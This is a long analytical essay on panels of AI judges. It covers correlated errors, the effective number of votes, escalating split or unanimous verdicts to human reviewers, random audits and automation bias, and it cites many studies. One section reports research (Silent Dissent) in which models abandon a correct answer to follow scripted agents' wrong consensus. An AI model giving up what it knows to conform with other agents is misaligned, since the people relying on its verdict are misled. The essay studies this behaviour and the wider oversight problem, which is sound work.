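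Green proposed moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review both, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Defenders of mandatory review can accept most of this. Their best reply is that a duty to provide a reviewer should include a duty to show that the review works. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, which is a sensible start, but an override rate alone doesn't show what share of the errors the reviewer catches. If the panel is wrong on 50 of 1,000 refusals and the officer reverses ten, the officer has caught at most a fifth of the errors.

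The bank could estimate how many errors there were by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the panel's verdicts. It could also put some refusals it knows are wrong into the officer's queue and count how many the officer corrects. If the officer corrects few of them, the bank has to change the review conditions or stop relying on the review as a safeguard.

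Green's criticism may apply less to appeals than to routine sign-off. An officer working through a queue sees the panel's reasons for refusing, and nobody argues the other side. On appeal, the man who nursed his mother can explain the four-month gap and bring documents that the jurors never had. The reviewer may still defer to the panel, so the council should test appeals as well. It could check how often decisions change when new evidence means they should.

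## Does agreement among jurors show that the verdict is right?

A pipeline that calls an adjudicator or a reviewer only when its jurors split releases every unanimous verdict unchecked. With three independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time, that would be fairly safe, because only 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. But real jurors read the same case, often through the same software, and were trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. The more often they do, the weaker the evidence a unanimous vote provides that the verdict is right.

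### Measuring shared errors

Error correlation is the degree to which jurors are wrong on the same cases. To measure it, a researcher scores each juror's verdicts on cases with known answers, giving 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The correlation between two jurors' scores is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases.

Suppose two jurors are each wrong on 20% of posts. If they erred independently, both would be wrong on 4% of posts. If both are in fact wrong on 12%, the correlation is

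(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

A third juror with the same error rate and the same correlation adds very little accuracy. In a common statistical model, where some cases are harder than others for every juror, this panel of three is right 81.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three independent jurors and 80% for one juror alone. It splits less often than the independent panel (on 24% of cases instead of 48%), but all three jurors are wrong more often (on 8.8% of cases instead of 0.8%). Escalating every split would therefore catch about half of the wrong majority verdicts, instead of 12 out of 13.

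*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested that statistical model against juries made of several copies of one language model. On two sets of paired answers, its predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by less than one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine. On the harder set, the correlation between copies' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. Going from one copy of the smallest Qwen3 model to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

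The effective number of votes expresses the same problem as a panel size. It is the number of independent jurors who would carry as much information as the actual panel. For *k* jurors whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of *c*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging *k* independent votes divides their random variation by *k*. Averaging correlated votes removes less of the variation because the votes partly repeat each other. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would remove the same amount. That number is *k* when *c* is 0 and one when *c* is 1.

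For nine jurors with an average correlation of 0.391, the result is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

At the same correlation, three jurors are worth 1.68 independent votes and five are worth 1.95. A panel of any size is worth at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56 independent votes.

### Nine models worth about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Its panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer.

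The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs. The best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%.

Kohli then estimated how well nine jurors with the same weaknesses as the real models would have done if they had made their mistakes independently. Kohli recorded how often each model confused one label with another, separately for pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, and drew simulated votes at random from those rates. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time. Since the simulation already allows for some pairs being harder than others, Kohli attributes most of the 22-point gap to mistakes the models share for other reasons.

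The obvious remedies did little:

- **Mixing developers.** Two models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, and two from different families 0.39. The most correlated pair of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each family was worth 1.93 votes.
- **Better vote counting.** Weighting each model by its measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates error rates from the votes alone, gave 70.7%, worse than a plain majority. Over four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap.
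- **Reasoning step by step.** When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Removing a juror sometimes improved the panel's accuracy, which rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the other three datasets, the best single model beat the whole panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though a platform needs labelled cases to identify that model.

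Panels of people seem to be more independent than panels of AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the estimate draws their labels from the same pool whose majority defined the right answer.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, reaches a different conclusion about why models fail on the same items. Across 27,842 test items, the median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After a further adjustment for item difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, so nearly all of the shared failure was consistent with shared difficulty.

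The two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree about an item, whereas adjustments like Zinner's normally estimate it from the models' own answers. An item that most models get wrong because of a shared blind spot would then count as hard, even if people find it easy.

The distinction matters much more to someone trying to build a better panel than to a platform deciding whether to release a unanimous verdict, since a wrong verdict is equally wrong under either explanation. Both studies also find that choosing jurors from different developers is a poor way to make them independent. In Zinner's data, which models failed together had almost no relation to which company made them.

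### Splits as an error detector

Kohli's results also provide a test of the rule that sends every split verdict to a person. All nine jurors agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on 251 of those (36.9%). The table assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and adds a looser rule under which a single dissent doesn't send the verdict to a person.

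| Rule | Cases reviewed | Wrong verdicts caught | Wrong verdicts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate if any juror dissents | 681 | 251 | 29 |
| Escalate if at least two jurors dissent | 503 | 213 | 67 |

The strict rule, which sends every split verdict to a person, catches 90% of the errors by reviewing 68% of the cases. Reviewing the same number at random would catch 68% of the errors, so disagreement among jurors does help identify errors, but the saving in reviews is modest. Allowing one dissenter saves 178 reviews but misses 38 more errors.

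With nine independent jurors, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong. The actual rate was more than 400 times as high.

On another 22 pairs, every juror was wrong but they chose different wrong labels, so the rule would send those pairs to a reviewer.

These proportions would not hold in an ordinary moderation queue. Kohli chose a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 pairs that every juror got wrong came from that third. On average, 35% of the human raters had chosen the panel's answer to those 51 pairs, so a reasonable person could defend some of the "errors".

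### Shared blind spots in fact-checking

False consensus is easier to study where the answer is a matter of fact. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took 300 true claims from a public fact-checking collection and made two sets of false versions. They made one by changing a number, such as a year or a count, and the other by swapping a named person, place or thing for a plausible alternative. Three small open models then accepted or rejected each claim without looking anything up.

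JuryProbe takes two measurements, both on false claims only. The first is the correlation between jurors' misses (the false claims they accept), which was 0.40 for claims with changed numbers and 0.37 for claims with changed names.

The second, false-consensus lift, compares how often all the jurors accept the same false claim with how often they would if they erred independently:

lift = observed rate of unanimous misses / product of the jurors' separate miss rates

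For changed numbers, the three miss rates multiplied together give about 5.1%. The jurors actually accepted 15.9% of the false claims unanimously, so the lift is 3.13. For changed names, the rate was only 3.1%, but independence predicts less than 0.2%, which makes the lift about 18. (These rates leave out any false claim that GPT-4o, used as an outside check, also failed to reject.)

A high lift doesn't always mean a serious problem. In a third set, the lift was nearly 55, but the observed rate was 0.3%, or one of 296 claims.

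Before using a panel, the researchers test it on labelled claims. They treat it as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Whenever a majority of a high-risk panel accepts a claim, the same three jurors judge it again, this time with a trusted reference text. Rejections stand because the researchers consider accepting a falsehood the more dangerous mistake.

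The next table shows the average results for changed numbers, converted to 150 false and 150 true claims.

| Rule | Claims checked against a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 0 | 64 | 87 |
| Check split votes | 140 | 30 | 114 |
| Check every acceptance (JuryProbe) | 151 | 0 | 87 |
| Check everything | 300 | 0 | 150 |

The 30 false claims that the split rule accepted are the ones that all three jurors accepted. JuryProbe's rule caught them with only 11 more checks. It also rejected 27 more true claims than the split rule did, because it never reviews a rejection. On these figures, checking every claim except those rejected unanimously would take about 211 checks and accept 114 true claims and no false ones, although Zhou and Lin did not test that combination.

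The perfect score is a best case, because each false claim differed from its reference by one edit and the jurors only had to spot the difference. When the claims were scientific and a deliberately weak search tool replaced the trusted references, the share of false claims accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to around 30%.

The two measurements also do less than the name suggests, because they only show when a platform can skip checks. Once they flag a panel, the policy is to check every acceptance. Skipping checks worked on one set of self-contradictory artificial claims, where it saved about 85 checks per 300 claims and raised the share of false claims accepted from 0.9% to 1.3%. Zhou and Lin never found a set of naturally occurring claims on which the panel's agreement was reliably safe.

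Using larger models did not prevent unanimous errors. Of 190 false scientific claims, the panel of smaller models unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of much larger open models unanimously accepted 21. When the panel of larger models rechecked its majority acceptances against the full abstracts of the relevant papers, the total number of false claims it accepted fell from 44 to 2.

Each reference gave the jurors a fact they had lacked. If the jurors never see the screenshot's caption, a fourth juror reading the same extracted text would probably also return *remove*. Giving the original three the full image might change all their verdicts.

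### Nine adjudicators and the same reviews

Scientific peer review is a harder test, because the jurors write long assessments and an adjudicator then reads them. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. They compared the results with the recorded human reviews, discussions and decisions.

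Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. Even combined, the eight reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The researchers also gave the reviews to nine AI adjudicators, each of which recommended accepting or rejecting the paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when given human reviews, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected after reading the AI reviews, but most favoured rejection after reading the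 human reviews.

A rule that escalates cases when the adjudicators disagree would have missed all of these cases. Adding adjudicators is unlikely to help much, because they all start from the same reviews and would find it hard to account for a weakness that no review mentions.

The comparison is biased, however, because the conference's committee read the human reviews before deciding. An adjudicator that reads the same reviews should therefore come closer to the conference's decision even if the reviews are no better. The conference can also be wrong about a paper, so the 11.2% measures unanimous disagreement with the human decision, which only partly overlaps with error.

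Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

### Agreement that comes from reading other jurors

Newsroom America reports that after the AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

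Ni and Zou (2026) isolated this effect in *Silent Dissent*. They asked a model a two-step factual question, such as which country a person was born in, where the model first has to recall the city. If the model answered correctly on its own, they showed it three scripted agents that all gave the same wrong answer, then asked again.

Of the four models tested, Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. A single dissenting agent rarely changed a model's answer.

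A small change to the transcript affected how often Qwen3.5-4B switched answers almost as much as the choice of model did. In the main experiment, the transcript included the model's own earlier answer. When Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)", Qwen3.5-4B switched on 89% of questions instead of 8%. The two middle models also switched more often, but Llama switched less often, on 71%. An engineer who trims old messages to save money could therefore turn a panel that doesn't switch often into one that does, without noticing.

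The researchers also examined the models' internal states just before they gave the wrong answer, using a technique that translates those states into the words a model is closest to producing. In three of the four models, the intermediate fact behind the original answer, such as the right city, was still clearly detectable. In Llama, it was barely detectable unless the model's earlier answer was hidden.

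Ni and Zou conclude that agents can agree less than their stated consensus suggests, but they don't claim that the models secretly believed the first answer. Inferring answers from the models' internal states is also not yet a better way to count votes. When copies of each model debated freely, the inferred answers were no more accurate in the first round than the stated ones.

Free debate also led far fewer agents to give up a right answer. On facts the models knew, only 29 Llama agents switched from a right answer to another agent's wrong one, and no other model had more than six agents that did so. Three scripted agents repeating one sentence is an extreme form of pressure, and the models are small.

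A pipeline can still avoid much of the problem with little extra work by recording each juror's verdict before the discussion starts and applying the escalation rule to those first votes. If the screenshot panel started at two to one and ended at three to nil, a person would still see the case. People would also review some cases where the discussion had corrected a mistake, so a platform should use labelled cases to check how often jurors switch from wrong to right.

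### What unanimity is still worth

Defenders of the disagreement rule can reply that it works without independent jurors, provided the error rate for unanimous verdicts is far enough below the rate for split ones to justify treating them differently. In Kohli's data, unanimous verdicts were wrong a quarter as often as split ones. In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' largest test on research abstracts, 98% of unanimous verdicts matched the human ones.

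This is a good reply, and it shows why correlation alone can't settle the matter. Whether a 9.1% error rate is acceptable depends on the costs. With the costs used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, the pipeline should release the unanimous verdicts if reviewers get 5% of such cases wrong, but send them to a person if reviewers never make mistakes.

Unanimity does not always lower the error rate. In the JuryProbe test with changed numbers, where half of the claims were false, 42% of the claims that all three jurors accepted were false, the same share as among claims accepted by two votes to one. Unanimity did help in the test with changed names, where about 8% of unanimous acceptances were false, compared with about 26% of two-to-one acceptances.

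Both tests used the same jurors and instructions, and differed only in the kind of mistake in the claims. A platform therefore can't assume that its unanimous verdicts will have the error rate found in a published study, or even the rate found in a different category of its own posts.

### Auditing unanimous verdicts at random

A platform can measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong by drawing a random sample of them and having a person decide each case afresh. If it reviews only split verdicts, it never learns how many wrong unanimous verdicts it releases.

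Suppose people audit 300 unanimous verdicts and find no errors. The upper limit on the true error rate, *R*, comes from the same calculation that Jung and colleagues use to set their thresholds, with 5% in place of 10%:

(1 − *R*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives an *R* of just under 1%, so the platform can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of audited cases gives roughly the same limit. With three errors in 300, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%. A panel as unreliable as Kohli's would produce around 27 errors, so the audit would clearly show its unreliability.

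At 10 per review, the audit costs 3,000 regardless of how many verdicts the pipeline releases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases, which would cost about 30,000.

As with a calibration set, copies of one meme count as roughly one case, and a low average error rate can hide a high error rate in one category. If only 30 of the audited posts quote abuse, and all 30 verdicts are right, the error rate on such posts could still be as high as 9.5%. A platform that worries about those posts has to sample them separately.

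The auditors also need to be good at finding errors. If they notice only half of the wrong verdicts, an audit of 300 verdicts that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

Human reviewers should decide before they see the panel's verdict. *CoworkerBench* (2026) describes a check on an AI judge that grades agents doing office work. Human reviewers failed 8 of the 73 runs that the judge had passed, or 11%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 19%. They had already seen the judge's rulings, which probably made them more likely to agree with it, so the true figure may be higher.

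*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a blind check on a panel of models that had decided whether AI-written reviews detected errors planted in scientific papers. One of the researchers repeated those decisions for a randomly chosen astrophysics paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written each review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, only the panel had credited the review with finding the error, which suggests that the panel was slightly too generous.

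The design is careful but narrow, since all 132 decisions concern one paper. There was also only one human judge, so we can't tell whether the panel or the person was wrong in the five disputed cases. A platform could send each disputed audit to a second person, which would add little work if disputes are as rare as they were here.

### Current models and a pipeline's own cases

Kohli's nine models are now old, but the evidence so far suggests that newer models are more likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

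*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) repeated the exercise in September and October 2026, comparing three recent low-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with JEV, the commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. Although JEV works so differently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of the cases where JEV was most confidently wrong. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%. The more expensive models from the same three companies repeated JEV's errors too.

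Some of the models' shared error may reflect the human raters' marking conventions more than a weakness the models have in common. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, JEV and all three language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters did. If the raters were in the habit of marking generously, every model would be "wrong" in the same direction, and a platform could fix much of the problem by adjusting the scale.

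None of these studies used posts from a live moderation queue, so a platform would have to take the measurements on its own cases, with its own jurors and prompts. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilised after about 200 to 300 labelled items. A platform would need more for ordinary posts, because if each juror is wrong on 5% of them, 300 posts contain only about 15 errors per juror, too few to measure precisely how much the jurors' errors overlap.

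The audited error rate on unanimous verdicts shows whether it is safe to release them. The correlation between jurors' errors helps to explain that rate and shows whether a different panel could lower it. If unanimous verdicts are wrong too often and the correlation is close to zero, the individual jurors are too inaccurate. If the correlation is high, adding similar jurors would waste money, and the platform should look for jurors with different information or send some unanimous cases to people.

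Whether agreement shows that a verdict is right can change as the claims being judged change. Zhou and Lin took a panel that had passed their test on self-contradictory claims and gradually replaced the false claims with ones containing changed numbers. By the end, the panel was accepting 43% of the false claims, and its original pass had not indicated that this would happen. When only a tenth of the false claims had been replaced, a fresh test on 190 labelled claims flagged the panel in nine trials out of ten. When the replacements contained changed names instead of numbers, the same test flagged it in only three out of ten.

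## Are people better judges of the disputed cases?

Under Chow's rule, sending a split verdict to a person is worthwhile only if *h*, the reviewer's chance of error on that case, is far enough below *p*, the panel's chance of error. Studies of panels often assume that it is. When researchers score a panel against human labels, they treat the human as right by definition, which sets *h* to zero without measuring it. A fair comparison needs reviewers who haven't seen the panel's verdict, since seeing it may change their own.

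### Cases that are hard for everyone

A platform may know how accurate its reviewers are on average, but the cases it escalates are harder than average. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people and two model judges marked the same answers to riddles. The people disagreed with each other about 3% of the time when the models agreed on whether an answer was right, and 27% of the time when the models split.

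Suppose the two people are equally accurate and err independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of

2 × *h* × (1 − *h*)

A rate of 27% gives an *h* of about 16%, and a rate of 3.2% gives about 1.6%, so a person is roughly ten times as likely to be wrong on the answers that a disagreement rule would escalate as on the rest. If the models split on one answer in ten, the person's average error rate across all answers is 3%. With a review cost of 10 and an error cost of 200, a platform that relied on this average would send splits to people whenever the panel got more than 8% of them wrong, when the true break-even point is 21%.

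The panel also does worse on these cases. In Kohli's data, the majority was wrong on 37% of the splits. The value of escalating them depends on whether the panel's accuracy falls further than the reviewer's.

Selection can also make people look worse than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* examined summaries of computer code chosen because three people had all scored them differently. GPT-4-turbo's chance-corrected agreement with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45, while the people's agreement with one another was about 0. Choosing the summaries this way was bound to make the human figure low. When the researchers put a person in the model's place and used the other two raters to determine which summaries were contested, that person's lead was about as large as the model's.

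Descriptions of code changes allow a better comparison, because six people rated each one. Each judge rated how well a description explained the reason for the change, and the table shows how closely those ratings matched the human median. The single person is compared with the median of the other five raters. Contested descriptions are those with ratings at least two points apart.

| Judge | All 400 descriptions | 200 contested descriptions |
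|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, separately | 0.60–0.64 | 0.50–0.56 |
| CodeVisionary, whose agents negotiate a score | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| SE-Jury, which combines independent verdicts | −0.04 | −0.16 |

The person's lead over the three single models nearly disappears on the contested descriptions. The two multi-agent systems did worse than the person on both sets, but they ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. On a different task, rating how readable code is, these two systems matched the human median about as well as a person did. The contested descriptions are also cases that divided people, and these only partly overlap with the cases that divide models.

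### Questions with a checkable answer

Li and colleagues came close to testing this directly in their study of GPT-6 Astra and JEV, the cheap judge that returns probabilities. One team member ruled on the cases where the two models disagreed, without seeing either model's verdict or the official answer.

GPT-6 and JEV disagreed on 69 of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in subjects such as logic, mathematics and coding. The person sided with GPT-6 on 57 of these and with JEV on one, and could not decide the other 11. Compared with letting GPT-6 settle every dispute, human review changed one verdict. It changed more on a sample of easier pairs, which included everyday chat, where the person sided with GPT-6 on 17 of 29 disputes and with JEV on five.

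This supports the view that a strong synthesising agent can settle disputes, at least when the answer is checkable. But the evidence is limited because the panel had only two models, and the study treats the person's rulings as correct, so it can't show how often the person was wrong.

The person also helped with cases that a disagreement rule would never have escalated, because the models agreed with each other. In a set of questions about whether evidence supported an answer, both models contradicted the official label on 26 of the cases reviewed. The person found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them.

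### AI reviewers against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with strong human reviews. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a full draft paper and write constructive comments before the author submits it to a journal. The study used all 124 eligible papers, which had 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed each paper. In one version it followed the same instructions as the experts, and in another it had its own prompt and could search the web.

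GPT-5.5 did most of the judging in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). It compared each pair of reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that one review in each came from a model.

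King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

The AI reviews kept their lead when the researchers rewrote the human ones in an AI style, which suggests that GPT-5.5 wasn't simply favouring the way models write. Showing GPT-5.5 the papers themselves also made little difference. The human check is weaker evidence because it covers only ten pairs. Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that a model generated the areas of comparison and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects.

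Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge every point in each review, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

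None of this shows who should decide a disputed paper. rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, so the study has no accept-or-reject verdicts to score. The study also covers every eligible submission, whereas a pipeline would escalate only the papers that divided its jurors. Turner would let AI do more to improve papers but leave the choice of what to publish to an accountable editor, who could call in human reviewers for hard cases. James Zou, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, similarly thinks AI is strongest at finding checkable errors and weaker at judging novelty and significance.

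The result is also compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that eight AI reviewers together scored papers only about as well as two or three people. Even when a single AI review is better than a single expert's, adding more AI reviewers can help little because they miss the same things.

### Questions where people set the standard

There is no answer key for which of two research proposals is better, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert preference as the standard. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 short proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had given the two proposals scores out of five that differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

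The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The estimate for people is 77%, based on comparing the preferences with scores from two other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first.

People are probably better at this, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and on the 52 pairs without them the human figure falls to about 70%, while Fable's best is 62%. When both proposals answered the same question and the prompt included that question, Fable was right on only 31% of pairs, apparently because it gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions to ignore this. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that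 Fable wrote little and could not search the web.

A bigger problem with using the 77% to justify escalation is that Baig and colleagues deliberately kept the clear cases, while a pipeline escalates the unclear ones. Before any discussion or filtering, the experts' preferences matched only 53% of the time. If a pipeline sent one of those pairs to a single expert, the verdict would depend largely on which expert received it.

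One person's opinion can be a weak guide to a group's even without such a filter. In *TasteBench* (2026), a food study despite the similar name, 627 untrained tasters rated products. A typical taster's preference between two products matched the other tasters' average ratings 65% of the time. The best model scored 66% on the same kind of comparison.

In the extreme case, raters are evenly divided over whether to keep the screenshot. Two reviewers would then disagree half the time, and neither would be making a mistake. A reviewer with the authority to choose can still settle the case, but the platform shouldn't record the reviewer's verdict as a correction of the panel.

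### One reviewer, several or a specialist

Extra reviewers help most when a clear majority of raters agree. The table gives the chance that most reviewers in a random group will agree with the majority of all raters.

| Share of raters in the majority | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

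Suppose again that a review costs 10 and an error 200. When 80% of raters agree, using three reviewers instead of one costs 20 more and prevents an average loss of about 19, so it isn't quite worthwhile. But the third reviewer can change the verdict only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time. Calling the third reviewer only in those cases gives the same verdicts for an average extra cost of about 13.

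Having two reviewers discuss a case may not help by itself. Across all the judgements in *TASTE*, agreement with other researchers was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%. Averaging two researchers' scores without a discussion gave 57%. A platform should therefore ask reviewers how confident they are, and perhaps pass the case to someone else when their confidence is low.

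Whether a case needs a specialist depends on why people disagree about it. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by cause. The last column below is an inference from those causes, and the researchers did not test it.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A second reviewer |
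| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Back to its author |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A specialist |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% | A specialist, or more evidence |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Whoever has the authority to set priorities |

The remaining disagreements were about how well a proposal answered its question or had other causes.

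A specialist is worth the extra fee if the fee is less than the loss the specialist prevents. If a general reviewer gets 20% of such cases wrong and a specialist 8%, and an error costs 200, the platform can pay the specialist up to 24 more per case.

Some disputed cases need more evidence before anyone else judges them. If the jurors never saw a screenshot's caption, the pipeline should fetch the full image and run the panel again. If running a piece of code would show whether it works, the pipeline should run it before asking for another opinion.

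### Testing reviewers on escalated cases

A platform can measure whether its own reviewers are more accurate than its panel. It draws a random sample of escalated cases and saves the panel's aggregate verdict on each. Reviewers then decide the same cases from the same material, without seeing the jurors' verdicts or reasons. The platform checks both sets of verdicts against later outcomes, such as an account holder confirming that a payment was fraudulent.

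Only the cases on which the reviewer and the panel differ affect the result. Suppose they differ on 90 of 300 cases, and the reviewer turns out to be right on 55 and the panel on 35. The reviewer's error rate is then lower by 20/300, or 6.7 percentage points, which is just above the break-even gap of five points in the running example. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 13 points, so the platform would need a larger sample to be confident that the reviews are worth their cost.

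The outcomes also have to cover both kinds of verdict. A platform that blocks an honest payment may never learn that the payment was honest, so it should investigate a random share of blocked payments. If the question is what most people would say, the verdict of a larger group of new raters can serve as the outcome. A dispute over whether a platform should display slurs at all has no later outcome, so no such test can show that the reviewer was right.

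## Do reviewers correct the machine verdict or follow it?

A reviewer who judges better than the panel when working blind may not do so after seeing the panel's verdict. Suppose the screen shows *remove* for the post that quotes abuse, followed by a fluent paragraph of reasons. A reviewer who would have chosen *keep* alone may now choose *remove*, and the platform then pays for a review that repeats the panel's answer. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" and list it among the hazards of using language models as judges.

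### How automation bias works

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias leads users to overlook problems that a machine failed to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The usual explanation, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, comes from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed both mistakes to how people divide their limited attention, giving less to a question that a machine seems to have answered.

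Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancer cases the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports.

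On those cases, readers looked at slightly fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47) and spent slightly less time on each. These changes are small beside the fall in detection, so reduced searching probably explains only part of it. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, presumably far more often than in a clinic, so the study shows how readers respond to a miss but gives little indication of how often misses happen in practice.

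An early answer also pulls later judgement towards itself, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a suggested figure either before or after reading background information, then estimated quantities. Estimates were about half as far from the figure as the true value was when people saw the figure first, and about two-thirds as far when they saw it afterwards. A panel's verdict is better evidence than an arbitrary number, so this shows only that the order matters.

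Diffused responsibility is the third proposed cause. A reviewer may feel that the panel has already decided, or that nobody will blame a person for agreeing with it. There is less evidence for this cause, and some of it comes from interviews. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists about an AI tool that looks for weak spots in the brain's arteries. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up its findings even when they doubted them, because of possible legal consequences. That is closer to fear of blame than to a loss of responsibility, but it also encourages reviewers to follow the machine.

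### Why a panel may be harder to resist

When several advisers agree, a person faces two further pressures to follow them. One is informational, because agreement looks like evidence, and the other is social, because people dislike standing alone. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people gave a plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials, on average, after everyone around them had given it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether a group of AI advisers has a similar effect.

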